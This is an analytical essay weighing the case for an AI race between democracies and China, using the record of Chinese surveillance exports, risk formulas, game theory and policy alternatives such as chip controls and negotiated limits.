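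The harm per sale could be greater than that forecast implies, because advanced AI automates more of the work, but China's hold over its customers could be weaker, because many of its best models are free to download. Huawei can withdraw engineers from a network it maintains, but Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, can't recall a model that a foreign ministry has already copied. Hosted services would give Chinese companies more control, including a chance to see what foreign officials ask.

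Amodei and Aschenbrenner are more worried about a state with AI so far ahead that no other country could resist it. The best argument for applying the export record to that scenario is that it shows what Beijing wants. China has had years of easy opportunities to promote its system, such as by lending only to governments that adopt Chinese-style laws, and nobody has shown that it generally does so. It has usually asked other governments to be friendly and to stay silent about China's own affairs. More power would help Beijing pursue these aims without necessarily expanding them.

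Venezuela also shows that power over a country doesn't automatically change how it is governed. The United States removed Maduro but left his vice-president in charge, and DFRLab found the surveillance system still fully operational in March. A dominant China might likewise accept any kind of government that obeyed it.

But China may have behaved modestly because it had too much to lose by doing more. If Weiss is right that fear of American sanctions limited China's support for Russia's war in Ukraine, a China that no longer feared sanctions would have one less reason for restraint. Similarly, Soviet exports in the 1930s would have been a poor guide to what the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945, when its army was already there.

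The export data also come from conditions very different from the ones people fear. Most of the deals were small and the buyer could usually have refused, so the records can't show what happens when a buyer has no choice. A shortage of skilled staff also limited many buyers, but that shortage would largely disappear if AI could do the work.

The case against extrapolating is stronger. Past conduct is some evidence about Beijing's aims, but almost none about what it could do with overwhelming power. The export studies therefore offer little reassurance to people who fear such power, and they don't support that fear either.

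The length of leads is more relevant. Raschka's three-month gap is at the bottom of the range that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive in war, but it is between a downloadable Chinese model and the best closed models on public sale. The gap between the two countries' unreleased models, which their armed forces might use first, could be larger or smaller.

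## What follows for the argument that democracies must race?

The export record gives only a weak reason to race, but it doesn't show that racing would be wrong. It helps to estimate how likely a Chinese lead would be to spread repression, but the case for racing also depends on other things. Racing has to change who leads, for long enough to matter. The country that wins has to restrain its own companies and government. The benefits also have to justify the added risk of an accident, in which people lose control of an advanced AI system with catastrophic results. Sales of cameras and firewalls provide almost no evidence about that risk.

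### How much accident risk would be worth it?

Suppose that preventing repression is the only reason to race and that added accident risk is the only cost. Racing is then worthwhile if:

added accident risk < reduction in the chance of a rival lead × chance that such a lead spreads repression × relative harm

The product of the first two terms on the right is the chance that racing prevents the repression. These terms cover only repression that would not otherwise occur, so they exclude anything an autocrat could have done with another supplier's tools. Relative harm is the harm of that repression divided by the harm of an accident. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than a dictatorship, which people might one day overthrow, would set this ratio below 1.

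In an example with invented values, racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead from 20 to 5 per cent, a reduction of 0.15. A Chinese lead has a 0.2 chance of spreading repression, and that repression would be half as bad as an accident. Racing is then justified only if it raises the risk of an accident by less than 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. On these values, a government should race if that would raise the risk from 5 to 6 per cent, but not if it would raise it to 7 per cent.

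The table changes only the chance that a Chinese lead spreads repression.

| Chance that a Chinese lead spreads repression | Highest added accident risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 points |
| 0.1 | 0.75 points |
| 0.2 | 1.5 points |
| 0.4 | 3 points |
| 1 | 7.5 points |

Even someone certain that a Chinese lead would spread repression should accept no more than 7.5 points of added risk, unless they also change the other values. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang warn that officials in a race might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes their comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Anyone who accepts the slogan would set relative harm above 1. Setting it to 2 and keeping the original values for the other terms would give a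 limit of 6 points.

Evidence from exports can change only the estimated chance that a Chinese lead spreads repression, and only part of that estimate. Suppose that 80 per cent of possible Chinese leads would bring only a larger share of the world market, with a 0.1 chance of spreading repression. The other 20 per cent would bring overwhelming power, with a 0.6 chance. The average chance is 0.2, as before (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6). If researchers proved that market share never spreads repression, the average would fall to 0.12 and the limit to 0.9 points, so more than half of this case for racing would remain. The actual evidence is less reassuring, because autocracies became moderately more repressive after buying from Huawei.

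### Is China racing?

Racing can't do much to reduce the chance of a Chinese lead if that chance is already small. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are the ones racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he also calls the story of a US–China race for dominance "in significant regards" a fiction and says the real race is between mostly American companies.

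Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on getting industries to use AI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The article adds that the government hasn't made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state AGI project would require.

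China also spends far less. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The highest estimate it cites for Chinese government funding is $56 billion. Even with that included, the Chinese total is less than a quarter of American private investment. Beijing has also turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had agreed to let China buy, because it wants its own chip industry. A government that expected a decisive race within a few years would probably have taken them.

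A defender of racing can reply that China might take the lead without a national plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders with much less money. Refusing foreign chips could also be a sensible way to prepare for a long contest. One commenter on the LessWrong post expects most of the geopolitical gains from AI to come from industrial automation, where China has a better chance.

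Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors also argue that the race story serves the companies that tell it. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official concluded this was a sales pitch. But someone with a financial interest in a claim may still be right, and China's plans and spending are better evidence of whether it is racing than the motives of American companies.

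If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the chance that China would lead if America didn't race might be 5 per cent rather than 20. Racing could then reduce that chance by at most 5 points, and the limit on added accident risk would be no more than 0.5 points. This would weaken the case for racing more than any plausible finding about camera sales would.

### Could racing provoke China to race?

Racing might even make a Chinese lead more likely, if it persuaded Beijing to start racing too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the choice as a game between two countries. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to country A and the second its value to country B.

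| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoff from a two-sided race was originally set at 2 for each country, then lowered to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. Even then, country A does better by racing whatever country B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would be better off if both held back than if both raced.

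The case for restraint therefore depends on how much A's choice influences B's. Let *q* be the chance that B races if A does, and *s* the chance that B races if A holds back. On average, racing is worth 4 − 3*q* to A and holding back 3 − 3*s*. Holding back is better only if *q* − *s* is greater than one-third. The United States should therefore hold back if racing would raise the chance of a Chinese race from 40 to 80 per cent, but should race if the chance would rise only to 60 per cent.

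The effect would have to be large, and there is little evidence of its size. Transformer reported that a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the Trump administration's talk of a race for dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This suggests some effect, but it is only one person's account.

The result also depends on the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If a two-sided race were worth −1 to each country, A would do better to hold back even if it knew B was racing. They are unsure whether a country in that position should race.

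### How long does a lead have to be?

A lead of a few months may be worth very little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and factories can't produce those as quickly as a laboratory can improve software. Spies might also copy the leading country's work before that country could use its advantage.

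Amodei answers that AI that helps build its successors could turn a short lead into a permanent one. Nobody knows whether that will happen. If short leads can't be decisive, a short Chinese lead would also be much less dangerous than he fears. That would reduce the benefit of racing as well as the chance of winning.

### Would the leader use its lead for safety?

Racing leaves less time to make each generation of AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next replaces it. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour, which helps only if a company can stop when a test finds it. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

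Aschenbrenner argues instead that a large lead would let the United States slow down at a dangerous moment. If he is right, racing could reduce the risk of an accident, and the limit would no longer matter. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China wouldn't attack before the United States gained a decisive advantage. It also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead to improve safety.

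The September 2026 debate over slowing AI development was a small test of that second assumption. After Amodei and other company heads called for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they make, but that staying ahead was important. Both remarks appear in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, President Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, from the same newspaper.

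So the president believed the country was ahead and still didn't want to use any of its lead to slow down. The company heads sounded more willing. Aschenbrenner could reply that the government would change its mind if the danger became obvious, but by then there might be little time to act.

There is no good estimate of how much accident risk racing adds. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Their answers concern the total chance that such AI appears, not how much racing adds to it or how likely a catastrophe is. The formula also leaves out war. An AI race could worsen tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and either power might risk a war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage. Any added risk of war should also count against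 racing.

### Who would restrain the winner?

A democratic lead in AI prevents repression only if the winning government doesn't use AI for repression itself. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that liberal democracy is unlikely to survive an American victory in a race to superintelligence. A system strong enough to give the United States a decisive advantage over other countries would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home.

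Amodei accepts part of this concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he proposes banning democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people. He doubts that existing American law is enough, because the government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could then infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He is less sure where to draw the line on autonomous weapons, since democracies may need them for defence, but he fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

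Those limits would answer much of the objection if they were law, but so far they are proposals. Amodei's company, Anthropic, also works with the government he wants to restrain. The Decoder reports that critics point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps the US immigration agency track migrants. These arrangements don't prove that Anthropic has violated Amodei's own limits, but they show that companies and governments will soon have to decide where those limits are.

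Racing may also make such laws harder to pass. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers treat AI leadership as a matter of national security, they create an almost irresistible argument against regulation. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Their website received funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer.

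If a democratic lead had a 0.05 chance of causing comparable repression, subtracting that from the 0.2 chance for a Chinese lead would reduce the limit from 1.5 to about 1.1 points. If the two chances were equal, this argument for racing would fail. Courts, elections and a free press are good reasons to think the chance is lower for a democracy, but the use of Pegasus in Spain and elsewhere shows it isn't zero.

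Another objection is that an American lead wouldn't by itself protect the Chinese people. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* notes Amodei's concession that they would suffer most from AI-enabled repression by the Communist Party. Chinese police already use language models that are good enough for much of their work, so this suffering is a reason to race only if an American lead would change how Beijing governs. Amodei hopes that isolating autocracies until they accept a bargain would bring about that change, but the export studies don't test this.

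### Measures aimed more directly at the harm

Governments can try to reduce the repression that imported tools cause without developing AI any faster. The table compares racing with five narrower measures.

| Measure | Finding in its favour | Finding against it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | American firms sold less surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies | Firms in democracies led the spyware trade and still supplied dozens of autocracies |
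| Controls on surveillance sales by all suppliers | Sandvine agreed to leave 56 countries after Washington put it on the Entity List | Pakistan replaced Sandvine's firewall within a year |
| Affordable alternatives with legal safeguards | Some governments turn to China because its help is quick and cheap | Many buyers already use several suppliers, so they may add the alternative and keep the Chinese system |
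| Support for courts and civil society | The rule of law, independent media and civil society seemed to protect against misuse of Huawei's technology | The clearest increases in repression were in autocracies, where courts and media are usually weak |
| Chip controls | Chinese surveillance companies rely heavily on American chips | A small language model could read a whole country's messages cheaply |
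| Negotiated limits | Beijing puts the party's security first, and AI that nobody controls would threaten it | Limits on the most advanced AI wouldn't stop sales of cameras or firewalls |

#### Controls on sales

Beraja and colleagues argue that governments should regulate trade in surveillance AI as they would trade in other products with "global externalities", meaning harm to people outside the countries making the deal. Such controls add no accident risk, so they could be worthwhile even if they prevented only a few purchases.

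But existing controls have large gaps. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, found it unclear how well the US Entity List was working, because surveillance companies' supply chains are hard to trace. Thousands of Chinese surveillance companies were not on the list and could still buy American technology. SenseTime was on it but wrote most of its own software, so losing American hardware mattered less. The State Department's guidance to exporters was detailed but not binding. A rule covering every supplier and based on how the buyer will use the product would close some of these gaps if enough exporting countries joined, though China has little reason to.

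#### Alternatives with safeguards

Legal safeguards can limit how a city uses surveillance technology, and in Valenciennes, France, they mattered more than the supplier. Huawei gave the city 240 facial recognition cameras in 2017, but according to Peterson and Hoffman, the city doesn't use all their features because French law bans real-time facial recognition.

But safeguards can disappear while the equipment remains. Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, has 335 cameras from Huawei, and after the 2021 coup the military regime removed legal protections against surveillance without a warrant. The generals could have used cameras from a democratic supplier just as easily, unless the supplier could switch off the software remotely.

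Peterson and Hoffman say that democracies should begin by using these tools responsibly at home, for example by requiring police to get a warrant before a facial recognition search. They also want democratic governments to help companies take part in setting international technical standards. Only Chinese companies have proposed standards for facial recognition at the UN's telecommunications agency, partly because participation can cost $300,000 a year per engineer. Many countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East have adopted those standards.

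Buyers may not want to choose between suppliers. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) notes that many states have hedged between great powers for decades and will probably continue. A cheaper system with safeguards should therefore appeal most to elected governments that mainly want less crime, since a ruler who wants to watch opponents has little reason to buy one.

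#### Courts and civil society

Support for courts, journalists and campaigners could protect people whichever country made the surveillance equipment, so it would still help if a government switched suppliers. Peterson and Hoffman suggest that civil society groups research abuses, publicly name the companies involved and warn local leaders about depending on one supplier.

The evidence for this approach is indirect. Carter and Carter found less misuse in countries with stronger institutions, but they didn't test whether foreign support strengthens institutions. Foreign support would probably help most in weak democracies such as Zambia, where campaigners can still work and voters can still remove a president. It would be far more difficult in Myanmar.

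#### Chip controls

Chip controls could reduce the chance of a Chinese lead without making American companies hurry. They might even let those companies slow down, so someone can consistently support both the controls and a slowdown. In early 2026 Amodei called chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck in building powerful AI. He thought China was several years behind in producing the most advanced chips in quantity, and that those years were likely to be the critical ones.

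American controls on chip exports to China grew out of the racing argument. In 2021 and 2022, American officials went from worrying about misuse of AI in general to worrying that an authoritarian China might reach AGI first, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. The Biden administration introduced sweeping controls in October 2022. The Trump administration has been less consistent. Its former AI adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

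According to Phenomenal World (2025), the Biden-era controls were at least as likely to have encouraged innovation in China as to have held it back. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is consistent with this, though China might have built up its chip industry even without the controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so controls could delay a Chinese lead but probably not prevent one forever.

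Chip controls are a better response to the fear of overwhelming power than to the surveillance trade, because much surveillance needs few chips.

#### Negotiated limits

In the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, an agreement to hold back would give each country a payoff of 3 instead of 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. China's ruling party has a particular reason to want one. The LessWrong post cites an idea from Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, that a party so concerned with keeping power might see uncontrolled AI as a rival. The post also gives a reason to doubt this, which is that officials in an authoritarian state may hide problems from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl.

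Each country would still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so it would work only if each could check that the other was complying. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thinks it has some chance on biological weapons, because dictatorships don't want bioterrorist attacks either. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to limit development fail. Such research would make whichever country built advanced AI first more likely to know how to control it.

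In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement between the United States and China to control AI as they have controlled other weapons (in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Just before the meeting, Rapley suggested in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) that Xi might tell the Americans to deal with their own AI if they feared losing control of it.
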